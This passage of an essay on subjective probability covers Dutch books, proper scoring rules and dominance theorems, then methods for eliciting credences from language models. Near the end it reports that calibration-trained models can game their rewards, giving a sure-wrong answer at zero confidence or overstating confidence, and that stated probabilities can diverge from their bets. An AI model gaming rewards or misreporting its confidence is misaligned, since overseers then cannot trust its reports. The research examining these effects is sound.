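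De Finetti denied that objective chances exist, so he could not have said that a quotient of 0.9 is wrong because the coin's true chance of heads is ½. Salmon's formula does not depend on objective chances, because f is only the fraction of bets that the agent won. If half the tosses land heads, an agent who bets on heads at a quotient of 0.9 loses an average of 0.4 per unit of stake.

De Finetti explained how an agent can learn from frequencies. He assumed exchangeability, meaning that the agent considers the order of the results irrelevant. If the agent also gives some credence to every range of possible biases, conditioning will bring his quotient closer and closer to the observed frequency. The agent who always quotes 0.9 satisfies exchangeability, but he has ruled out every other bias in advance.

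### Tempered personalism

Abner Shimony, who introduced strict coherence in 1955, later argued for further limits on credences in "Scientific Inference" (1970), a position he called tempered personalism. As Salmon summarises it, the limits come from experience. Hypotheses that serious scientists propose sometimes succeed, so nobody should give them a negligible probability. Claims of scientific infallibility have a bad record, so nobody should be nearly certain of such hypotheses either. Because science is difficult, people should also leave a fairly high probability for the "catchall" hypothesis that nobody has yet thought of the right answer.

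Giving even a small credence to the coin being fair can greatly improve the coin bettor's later quotients. Suppose he is 99 percent sure that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, but has a credence of 1 percent that it is fair. He first quotes about 0.896 for heads, almost as bad as before. After conditioning on ten tosses with five heads, he is 63 percent confident that the coin is fair. After twenty tosses with ten heads, he is 99.6 percent confident of it, and his quotient for heads is about 0.501.

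It also limits how much he can lose under Kelly's rule. If he divides his fortune at even odds according to his current credence before each toss, then after h heads and t tails he has

0.01 + 0.99 × 1.8ʰ × 0.2ᵗ

of his original fortune. This is what he would have if he had given 1 percent of his money to a bettor who was sure the coin was fair, and the rest to one who was sure of the 90 percent bias. The first bettor's bets on heads and tails always cancel, so that 1 percent is safe whatever happens. If his initial credence in a fair coin were 10 percent, he would always keep at least 10 percent of his fortune.

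This is a practical advantage of applying regularity to hypotheses about the coin as well as to sequences of results. But regularity alone would let him give the fair coin a credence of one in a billion, which would protect only a billionth of his fortune. Shimony's advice to avoid extreme credences would protect more, but it is based on the record of past hypotheses rather than on anything about betting. Accepting that advice means accepting Salmon's point that rational credences depend on facts about the world. Salmon went further and treated the initial probability of a hypothesis as an estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind succeed. He saw no serious disagreement here with a personalist who uses all their relevant experience.

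Tempered personalism does not determine exactly what the bettor should quote. The catchall hypothesis is especially difficult, because he cannot calculate the probability of heads given a hypothesis nobody has thought of.

### Tying credence to chance

A more direct response adds a rule connecting credences with chances. The best-known such rule is David Lewis's Principal Principle, from 1980. If an agent knows that the chance of heads is ½ and has no better information about the result, such as a glimpse of the coin after it landed, his credence in heads should be ½. This rules out a quotient of 0.9 on heads when he knows the coin is fair.

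Anyone who accepts such a rule accepts most of what Salmon wanted, because it implies that a coherent agent can still be irrational for ignoring a fact about the coin. But Lewis used rational credence to explain what chance is, whereas Salmon wanted objective frequencies to determine what credences people should have, a view he also attributed to Ramsey.

The rule helps less when the agent does not know the chance. He must then average over the chances he considers possible, and if he wrongly thinks a bias towards heads is very likely, he can arrive at 0.9 without breaking the rule. Averaging also gives the urn bettor ½ both before and after the large sample, so he still needs another guide to how much to bet.

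It can also be unclear which chance or frequency he should use. Salmon discusses Laplace's example of a coin biased in an unknown direction. He imagines a mint where each blank disk lands on one particular side three times out of four. Another machine then stamps heads on a randomly chosen side. A new coin from this mint therefore has either a ¼ or a ¾ chance of landing heads, although half of all first tosses land heads.

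Suppose a gambler agrees to buy a hundred $1 bets on heads at 50 cents each. If he uses a new coin for every toss, he will usually finish within about $5 of where he started. If he tosses the same coin a hundred times, he will probably win or lose about $25. Mellor accepted that the reasonable quotient for the first toss depends on what counts as repeating the bet. Salmon thought it simpler to say that the toss belongs to two sequences with different frequencies, and that the gambler's results depend on which one he plays.

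## Proper scoring rules as an alternative to bets

In de Finetti's betting arrangement, an agent with a hunch about the opponent's intentions can strategically quote a betting quotient that differs from his degree of belief. In his later work, de Finetti removed the opponent. The agent states a probability for each event and receives a penalty that depends only on the stated probabilities and which events occur. Berkovitz reports that de Finetti also worried that either side of a bet could exploit a difference in information, competence or shrewdness, and that he thought penalties would improve psychological experiments on how people judge probabilities.

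De Finetti's penalty was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is now called the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, though de Finetti reported that he had invented the rule himself.

### Why an honest report is best

Suppose a forecaster has credence p in rain and states the probability x. His penalty is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry, so he expects a penalty of

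p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

He cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero if he states his credence and positive otherwise, so honesty is his single best choice. This makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln x if it rains and −ln(1 − x) if it stays dry. The forecaster's expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope as x increases is

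−p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x) = (x − p)/(x(1 − x)).

The slope is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the expected penalty is again lowest at x = p.

Some natural penalties lack this property, such as the unsquared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The table shows the expected penalty under each rule for a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain. It extends a comparison in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007).

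| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.678 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.3300 | 0.984 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | Infinite | 0.40 |

Under the plain difference, he does best by claiming to be certain of rain.

### The dominance theorem

De Finetti gave a second definition of coherence, based on penalties. A set of forecasts is coherent in this sense if no other set for the same events has a lower total penalty however the events turn out. He proved that under the Brier score, these are exactly the forecasts that are safe from a Dutch book.

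For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. One of the two must be true and the other false, so his total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. If he stated 0.5 for both, his total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. He can therefore see, without knowing anything about A, that he would do better with 0.5 for both.

Predd and colleagues proved the general result for any finite list of events and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule:

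1. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every case.
2. If a set of forecasts is coherent, every other set has a higher total penalty in at least one case.

The second part follows from propriety. A coherent forecaster expects a lower penalty from his own number for each event than from any other number, so he expects a lower total penalty from his own set than from any rival set. No rival set can therefore do at least as well as his in every case, because its expected total would then be no higher than his.

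Continuity matters for the first part. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane consider a strictly proper but discontinuous rule that adds half a point to the Brier score when the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5. Under this rule, forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A have a total penalty of 1.15 if A is true and 0.95 if it is false. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65 have a lower penalty in both cases, but they are also incoherent, and no coherent pair does better than the original forecasts in both cases.

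The theorem also covers conditional forecasts, if the penalty applies only when the condition is true. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the same forecasts are then coherent whether coherence is defined by bets or by penalties.

### Projection onto the coherent set

De Finetti's proof for the Brier score is geometric. We plot the forecast for A on one axis and the forecast for not-A on the other. The perfect forecast is the point (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the perfect forecast. Coherent forecasts add up to 1, so they lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

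The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The segment joining these points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end of the line is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end plus the squared length of the segment. That squared length is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the difference between the two squared distances, 0.52 and 0.50.

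If the two forecasts add up to 1 + e, moving to the nearest coherent pair reduces the total penalty by e²/2, whether or not the event occurs. A Dutch book against the same forecasts, with a $1 stake on each bet, costs the agent e dollars. Small inconsistencies therefore matter less under the Brier score than in betting. An excess of 0.2 costs the agent 20 cents in bets and adds 0.02 to the penalty, while an excess of 0.02 costs 2 cents and adds only 0.0002.

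With more events, each case is still a point, and the coherent forecasts fill the flat-sided shape with these points as its corners. If a forecast lies outside the shape, the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the forecast is. For other continuous proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure, and the same argument works. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of credences is.

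### Credences of 0

The nearest coherent forecast may still be open to a weak Dutch book. Suppose someone states probabilities of 0.6 for a home win and 0.5 for an away win, without stating one for a draw. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which implies a probability of 0 for a draw. Switching to that pair reduces their total Brier penalty from 0.41 to 0.405 for a home win, from 0.61 to 0.605 for an away win, and from 0.61 to 0.505 for a draw. Regular forecasts such as 0.54 and 0.44, which leave some probability for a draw, would also beat the original in every case, but they don't beat 0.55 and 0.45 in every case.

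So the dominance theorem supports only weak coherence. A forecaster can meet its conditions and still violate regularity, which is a further requirement. The next table compares forecasts of 0.6 for a home win, 0 for a draw and 0.4 for an away win with a rival set that gives a draw a probability of 0.01.

| Result | Penalty for 0.6, 0, 0.4 | Penalty for 0.595, 0.01, 0.395 |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.32000 | 0.32015 |
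| Draw | 1.52000 | 1.49015 |
| Away win | 0.72000 | 0.72015 |

The rival does better if there is a draw and slightly worse otherwise. In betting, the agent with a credence of 0 in a draw could refuse to give away a bet on it without losing anything. Under the Brier score, he can protect himself against a draw only by moving away from 0, which slightly worsens his score in the cases he considers possible. Predd and colleagues' theorem implies that if a rival set of forecasts never does worse than the original, the original must be incoherent, and some coherent set beats it in every case. The Brier score therefore has no counterpart of the weak Dutch book.

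The logarithmic score penalizes a credence of 0 much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01, 9.2 for 0.0001, and infinite for 0, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. If someone has a credence of 0.003 in a draw and rounds it to 0, the rounding adds only 0.000009 to his expected Brier penalty but makes his expected logarithmic penalty infinite.

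Even so, the logarithmic score gives no independent argument for regularity. The rival forecasts in the table also do slightly worse under it if either side wins, so they do not dominate the forecast of 0. And a forecaster who is certain there will be no draw expects never to incur the infinite penalty, so the penalty deters only people who already think a draw has some chance.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

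Salmon's complaint about coherent bettors applies to scores too. If the chance of an event is c and the forecaster states x, his average Brier penalty is c(1 − c) + (x − c)², by the same algebra as in the proof of propriety. The squared error (x − c)² is the extra penalty for not stating the chance.

The agent who gives a fair coin a 0.9 probability of heads expects an average penalty of 0.09 per toss, but his average is actually 0.41. It would have been 0.25 if he had stated 0.5. His forecast is coherent, but its error adds 0.16 to his average penalty, compared with the 0.02 added by the incoherent pair of 0.6 and 0.6.

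Someone who rejects objective chances, as de Finetti did, can replace c with the fraction of tosses that landed heads. As Berkovitz points out, the forecaster's actual loss over many similar events is lowest when his forecast equals their frequency. After a single event, however, the lowest possible score goes to whoever was certain of the right answer, so one good score is weak evidence of good judgement.

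### From penalties to norms of belief

The dominance theorem suggests an argument for coherence that avoids betting. In 1998 James Joyce treated the penalty as a measure of how far credences are from the truth. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is then more accurate however the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such arguments from Dutch book arguments because they appeal to the value of the beliefs themselves, not to the results of the choices those beliefs lead to.

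The difficulty is explaining why accuracy should be measured by a strictly proper rule. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Measured by the plain difference between credence and truth value, credences of ⅓ in each colour are off by a total of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. Credences of 0 in all three colours are off by only 1, although one of the balls is certain to be drawn. The plain difference therefore favours incoherent credences in this case. Someone who already accepts the probability axioms has good reason to reject this measure, but Joyce's argument was supposed to establish those axioms.

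Levinstein also reports the objection that whether one set of forecasts dominates another can depend on which proper rule is used. For example, forecasts of 0.42 for A and 0.58 for not-A dominate forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score. For some incoherent credences, there may be no single set of coherent credences that dominates them under every acceptable rule. If someone with such credences has not chosen a rule, it is unclear which credences he should prefer to his own. Levinstein doubts that this objection succeeds.

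The argument also assumes that the penalties for separate forecasts can be added up. Berkovitz thinks this exposes it to the same challenge as the package principle in betting, since the importance of one forecast may depend on the others. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) reduces this problem by extending the theorem to strictly proper scores that are not sums of separate penalties.

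### Scores as mixtures of small bets

Levinstein's own defence of proper scoring rules returns to betting. It relies on *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989), which shows that a proper score is equivalent to a mixture of small bets at different prices.

Suppose someone offers the forecaster a bet that pays $2 if it rains. The betting quotient q is drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the price is 2q dollars, and he buys the bet if q is below his stated probability x. His regret is how much worse he does than someone who knew the weather in advance. If it rains, he regrets every bet he refused, and each would have gained him 2(1 − q) dollars. If it stays dry, he regrets every bet he bought, and each cost him 2q dollars. Averaging over all the possible prices gives

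- rain: ∫ 2(1 − q) dq from x to 1 = (1 − x)²
- no rain: ∫ 2q dq from 0 to x = x²

These are the two Brier penalties, so the Brier score is the average regret of someone who uses his forecast to decide whether to buy a $2 bet at a random price.

This also explains why a forecaster expects to do best by stating his actual credence. If his credence is 0.6 but he states 0.9, he will buy bets at quotients between 0.6 and 0.9, which he considers too expensive. The quotient falls in this range 30 percent of the time, and by his own estimate he then overpays by an average of 30 cents. His expected cost is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the squared difference between 0.9 and 0.6.

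The 0.9 forecaster of the fair coin loses less with random prices than in Salmon's bets, where he always traded at his own quotient and lost an average of 0.4 per unit of stake. His mistake now matters only when the price falls between 0.5 and 0.9. This happens 40 percent of the time and costs him an average of 40 cents on a $2 bet, so his average loss across all prices is 16 cents. An opponent who could choose the price would pick the one that cost him most.

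Other scores give more weight to some prices than to others. If m(q) is the weight on quotient q, the general penalties are

- if the event happens: ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq from x to 1
- if it does not: ∫ q m(q) dq from 0 to x

A constant weight of 2 on every price gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(q(1 − q)) on each price q gives the logarithmic score, which puts more weight on prices near 0 and 1. The score is strictly proper if every range of prices has some weight. If a range has none, the forecaster could misstate his credence within that range without making any decision worse.

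The bets can stand for other decisions. In Levinstein's example, Alice will get wet if it rains and she has no umbrella, but carrying one on a dry day is a nuisance. With the values he assigns to these outcomes, she should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.4. It matters only whether her credence is above or below 0.4, just as it would if she were deciding whether to buy a bet at that quotient. If she doesn't know which decisions she will face, she can average over them, weighting each by its probability and its stakes.

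On this account, the right score depends on what the forecast is for. Someone buying insurance cares a lot whether the probability of a house fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, so the logarithmic score is roughly suitable. But it keeps distinguishing between ever smaller probabilities, and Levinstein notes that hardly any practical decision depends on whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten million.

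Levinstein convincingly explains why a coherent person should evaluate forecasts with a proper score. His explanation is not a separate argument for coherence, because he assumes that the person is coherent, on the grounds that she would otherwise be open to a Dutch book.

### Infinitely many forecasts

De Finetti defined coherence in two ways: as avoiding a sure loss from bets, and as avoiding forecasts that some rival set of forecasts would outscore in every case. The definitions are equivalent for finitely many events, but *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that they can differ for infinitely many. In de Finetti's lottery, for example, an agent assigns probability zero to each of infinitely many tickets, so he is willing to give away a bet on every ticket. He is then sure to lose, because one ticket must win. Yet no rival set of forecasts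 would get a better Brier score than his in every case.

The reason is simple. Whichever ticket wins, the zeros have a total penalty of 1. If a rival gives ticket k the probability qₖ, its total penalty when that ticket wins is

1 − 2qₖ + (the sum of the squares of all the q's).

The forecasts qₖ would do better in every case only if each were more than half the sum of their squares. Since that sum would have to be positive, every qₖ would be above the same positive number. But then the sum of the infinitely many squares would be infinite, and no qₖ could exceed half of it. So an agent who rejects countable additivity can accept infinite sums of Brier scores in this lottery, although he cannot accept infinite sums of bets.

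Scoring rules do not protect the agent once conditional forecasts are included. In the earlier example, where a coin determined how someone drew a number, the agent's credence in heads was ½, but it was 1 conditional on each number. Suppose he states all of these forecasts and is scored on the unconditional one and on the conditional one whose condition comes true. His total Brier penalty is 0.25 if the coin landed heads and 1.25 if it landed tails. Stating 0.75 throughout would reduce these penalties to 0.125 and 1.125. Schervish and colleagues prove that both kinds of coherence can fail in this way when the unconditional probability lies outside the range of the conditional ones.

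The logarithmic score has a further problem with these credences. Suppose the forecaster has to estimate 1 divided by the winning number. He is certain that this quantity is above 0, but gives probability 1 to its being below any positive number we name, so his expected value for it is 0. If he states 0, the version of the logarithmic score for such quantities gives him an infinite penalty whichever number wins. Any small positive estimate has a finite expected penalty, but a smaller one always has a lower expected penalty, so he has no best report.

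### When scores do not elicit credences

The proof that a forecaster does best by reporting honestly assumes that his credences are coherent. Berkovitz considers a forecaster with credence a in an event and b in its negation, who weights the two Brier penalties by those credences. This forecaster would minimise a(1 − x)² + bx² by stating x = a/(a + b). With credences of 0.6 and 0.9, he would state 0.4 for the event and, by the same reasoning, 0.6 for its negation. These forecasts would be coherent, so anyone reading them would miss that his credences were incoherent.

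The proof also assumes that the forecaster minimises his expected penalty, which he may not do when the score determines how much money he receives. Suppose he receives $100 minus $100 times his Brier score, and values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less to him. If his credence in rain is 0.8, an honest forecast pays $96 if it rains and $36 if it does not. Because he is risk-averse, he prefers to state about 0.74, which is closer to 0.5 and pays about $93 if it rains and $45 if it does not.

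De Finetti's version of the score divided each difference by a constant, chosen in advance to keep the sums of money within a range where people value each dollar about equally. *Dual Scoring* describes another common remedy, which is to reward forecasters with lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Since the forecaster can only win or not win, in theory his attitude to risk no longer matters and he should maximise his chance of winning.

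A forecaster may also care about what other people do with the forecast. Suppose an adviser pays a fine of $100 times her Brier score, but her client invests more when her forecast is higher, so that she earns $20 times the probability she states. Her best report is her credence plus 0.1, so if her credence that the investment will succeed is 0.6, she should state 0.7. To make the distortion ten times smaller, the client would have to make the fines ten times larger, which would make risk aversion a bigger problem. A stake in the outcome alone would not distort the report of someone who values every dollar equally, because her report cannot change that stake.

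Competition can remove the incentive for honesty even when no forecaster has an outside interest. Suppose ten forecasters all have a credence of 0.6 in rain, and the one with the lowest penalty wins a prize, or shares it in a tie. If all ten state 0.6, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one states 0.61 instead, he wins the whole prize if it rains, which he thinks has a 60 percent chance. He gains by misreporting even though each forecaster's score is strictly proper, because the prize depends on how the scores rank.

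Finally, a forecast can affect the event it predicts. A prediction that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money. In *Dominating countably many forecasts* (an earlier draft of the 2014 paper), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) use such effects to draw a second contrast between bets and scores. We can apply their numbers to the bank. A forecaster considers giving probability 0.6 to its survival and 0.9 to its failure. Coherent forecasts of 0.35 and 0.65 dominate these.

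| Result | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.35 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 0.970 | 0.845 |
| Bank fails | 0.370 | 0.245 |

But suppose he believes that his incoherent forecasts would cause a run and make the bank almost certain to fail, while any other forecasts would leave it almost certain to survive. He then expects a penalty of about 0.37 from the incoherent pair and 0.845 from the coherent one, so he prefers the incoherent pair, even though its penalty is higher whether the bank fails or survives. Every other pair that dominates his incoherent forecasts would also give him a penalty above 0.50 if the bank survived.

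The Dutch book argument does not have this weakness. If he buys $1 bets at quotients of 0.6 and 0.9, he loses 50 cents whether the bank survives or fails, whereas he would have lost nothing by refusing to bet. His influence on the bank does not change that comparison. Under the Brier score he cannot refuse, but he can do better than either pair by stating 1 for survival and 0 for failure. The bank will then almost certainly survive, and he expects almost no penalty. That forecast is coherent and probably accurate, but it reveals little about how safe he thought the bank was before he spoke.

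## How probabilities are obtained from language models

De Finetti's bets and penalties rely on a person wanting to avoid losses. A language model has no money and no obvious stake in its score, so researchers usually ask it for a probability or infer one from how it answers.

A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different answers.

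### A stated number

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue by 2027. They told the model to analyse the question and finish with a probability between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. They then had it restate the number alone so that a program could read it. For questions with many possible answers, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) prompts the model for a short guess and the probability that the guess is correct.

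One reply may be unrepresentative, since the model might give a different number on another run. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead reads the model's probability for every possible reply from "0%" to "100%". This would show, for example, that a model that answered 80 percent was equally likely to answer 60.

### The probability of an answer token

Researchers can also ask for a single letter, T for true or F for false, and read the two token probabilities directly. Pal and colleagues calculate the confidence as

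P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)).

If T has probability 0.56 and F has 0.14, dividing T's probability by their sum gives 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. The other 0.30 belongs to tokens that are not valid answers. When these tokens have most of the probability, the ratio describes only a small part of the model's possible output.

This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some developers do not provide. It also leaves no room for the model to write out its reasoning before answering. But it avoids rounding, and in principle it never gives exactly 0 or 1, because the model assigns every token a nonzero probability.

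The probability a model prints can differ from the one implied by its token probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compares the two on 200 professional texts. Probabilities calculated from the model's possible continuations were seven percentage points more accurate than the printed ones and scored better on both proper scoring rules, so the model's predictions contained information that its printed numbers left out.

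### The frequency over repeated samples

A third method needs only the text the model produces. Pal and colleagues had a model answer each question by always picking the most likely token. They also sampled 100 replies to the question and had another model count how many agreed with that answer. If 83 agreed, the confidence was 0.83. With 100 samples, the standard error of this figure can be as high as five percentage points.

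The frequency of an answer shows how reliably a model gives it, which may differ from the model's estimate of the answer's probability. Suppose a model would state a probability of 0.7 for rain, and answers "yes" whenever its estimate is above one half. It will answer "yes" 100 times out of 100, so the confidence computed from frequency is 1. Anyone who used that figure to price bets would sell bets on a dry day for nothing.

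In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples, 0.13 when the model stated it as a number, and 0.43 when it was taken from token probabilities. The comparison is rough because the averages cover partly different models and tasks.

### Choices among offered bets

The method closest to Ramsey's is to offer bets and see which ones the model takes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered bets that gain r points if an event happens and lose one point if it does not. The model puts up one point of a total stake of r + 1, so the betting quotient is 1/(r + 1). They set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, for quotients of about 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A model that accepts the bet at 4 to 1 but refuses it at 2 to 1 acts like someone with a credence between 0.20 and 0.33.

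A single choice shows only whether the model's betting quotient is above or below the one offered, and the choice may vary from run to run. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the credence at which a model was equally likely to accept or refuse each bet.

### Mentioning a payoff and applying one

Nothing happens to a model that loses one of these bets. Pal and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert trader and tell it that no real money is changing hands. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that studies of people can assume their subjects want more money. It is hard to justify any such assumption about a model, or to convince it that a promised reward is real.

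When told that their probabilities would be judged by a squared-error (Brier) score, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their numbers about as much as they normally did between runs, while Llama 4 Scout changed its numbers considerably more. The small changes are hard to interpret because an honest forecaster would keep the same number whether or not it was scored this way, and so would a model that ignored the statement about scoring.

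Mentioning a reward can still change how a model writes. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems with prompts that offered praise for either caution or confidence. The model hedged in 13 to 17 percent of its answers when offered praise for caution and in 4 percent when offered praise for confidence. Its accuracy was the same under both prompts at one reasoning setting and somewhat higher under the cautious prompt at the other, but each group had only 24 runs.

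In training, by contrast, the payoff changes the model. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a model answered trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. A program checked each answer and calculated a reward from the logarithmic score, and training made high-scoring confidence statements more likely. This method does not depend on the model having a desire for the reward or information about it. Calibration improved substantially, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data. But because the procedure changes the model's reports, it cannot show what the model's credences were before this training.

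If a model chooses both its answer and its confidence, and training penalizes only the Brier score, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong with a confidence of 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by fixing the answer before they train the confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which also trains models with proper scoring rules, combines the score with a reward for correct answers.

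A reward that includes a Brier penalty can still encourage a model to misstate its confidence if the bonus for a correct answer depends on its stated confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus equal to that confidence, x, and the Brier penalty is subtracted from the reward. If the model has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is highest at x = 1.5p, so a model that is right 60 percent of the time does best by stating 90 percent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models learn to exploit rewards of this general kind.

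### Whether models bet on their stated probabilities

If a stated number is the model's credence, the model should bet accordingly. Pal and colleagues first offered seven models a market that priced heads on a fair coin at 0.25 or 0.75, and all except Gemma 2 consistently bet on the right side. They then gave the models market prices for 366 Metaculus questions and asked how they would bet up to $100. No model bet on the side implied by its own stated or token probability more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT-4o models often did so less than half the time.

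Moving an estimate part of the way towards the market price does not explain the reversals. The price is evidence, so a model that did this would sensibly bet less, but it would still bet on the same side. The models may instead have formed a new estimate when they bet, as instructed. They mostly chose the same side whether the prompt described a cautious bettor or one who valued every dollar equally, which suggests that the estimates behind their bets were fairly stable but different from the ones they had stated.

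Stronger models have since done better. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, three asking for a probability in some form and 13 asking for a decision. They tested whether a single number for each case could predict all 16 answers. It did so well for the best models, and one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this.

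Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a doctor states a 30 percent risk for two groups of patients but treats only one group, and the treated patients turn out to be ill more often. The doctor's decisions then reflect something that the stated risk does not. The researchers found this pattern for every model they tested on four diagnosis tasks. Predicting the diagnosis from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. A model whose decisions added no information could still be misreporting its credences, as long as it did so consistently.

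Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, averaged five stated probabilities for each case, then described a decision about the same case in a new conversation. Small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), often chose actions that contradicted the probability they had stated. They also changed that probability when they saw the losses a mistake would cause, although the evidence was the same, so offering these models a bet can change the probability the bet is supposed to measure.

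### Whether the number is a belief

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, most of the credences reported in the literature could be wrong, because the methods used to obtain them may not measure credences.

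*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that token probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. A model continuing a story narrated by a flat-earther should give the word "flat" a high probability, even if it would say elsewhere that the Earth is round. The probabilities a model states in its answers are also ambiguous. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes a person's credence, which shows in their bets and other choices, from how strongly their evidence supports a claim. Carnap thought the two should ideally match, but he did not think they were the same. A model that answers "What is the probability of rain?" might be assessing the evidence without having any confidence of its own.

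Some philosophers attribute beliefs to anything whose actions we can predict well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. On this interpretationist view, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the strongest models have credences, at least about the kinds of cases they tested. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) instead propose requirements that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, including that the model uses it. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything.

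It is also unclear whether a credence would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

If a company uses a model's numbers as betting quotients, an opponent can exploit any incoherence in them whether or not they are the model's beliefs, because the Dutch book theorem is about prices. Whether they are beliefs matters for the further claim that the model is irrational, which depends on its credences matching its betting quotients.

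### Two prices for one claim

The simplest book against a model relies only on two wordings of a question expressing the same claim. Suppose the model's price for the claim is 0.7 under one wording and 0.3 under the other. The opponent buys a $1 bet on the claim for $0.30 and sells one for $0.70, gaining $0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

| Claim | Bet bought for $0.30 | Bet sold for $0.70 | Opponent's total |
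|---|---|---|---|
| True | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | +$0.40 |
| False | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | +$0.40 |

The opponent makes 40 cents either way. The two stakes total $2, so her guaranteed profit is 0.2 per unit of total stake, or half the difference between the prices. Ramsey called this kind of inconsistency absurd. A person may remember the first price and repeat it, but a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the opponent can try many wordings and trade on the highest and lowest prices.

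*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that the standard way of training language models can produce probabilities that vary with the style of the text. Developers first train a model to minimise the logarithmic score of its predictions for the next token. The score is strictly proper, so a perfectly fitted model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, including how they vary with style.

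Suppose two equally large groups of authors disagree about a claim. The first group always asserts it and writes formally 70 percent of the time. The second always denies it and writes formally 30 percent of the time. If each group has written 500 texts, the numbers are:

| Style | Assert the claim | Deny the claim | Share asserting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 350 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Informal | 150 | 350 | 0.3 |

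A perfectly fitted model therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in informal text. In general, if each group uses its preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two probabilities differ by ρ. Dragonevskiy gives the resulting betting profit as ρ, counting one unit on each side, which is ρ/2 per unit of total stake. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the difference, because the model already matches the text exactly.

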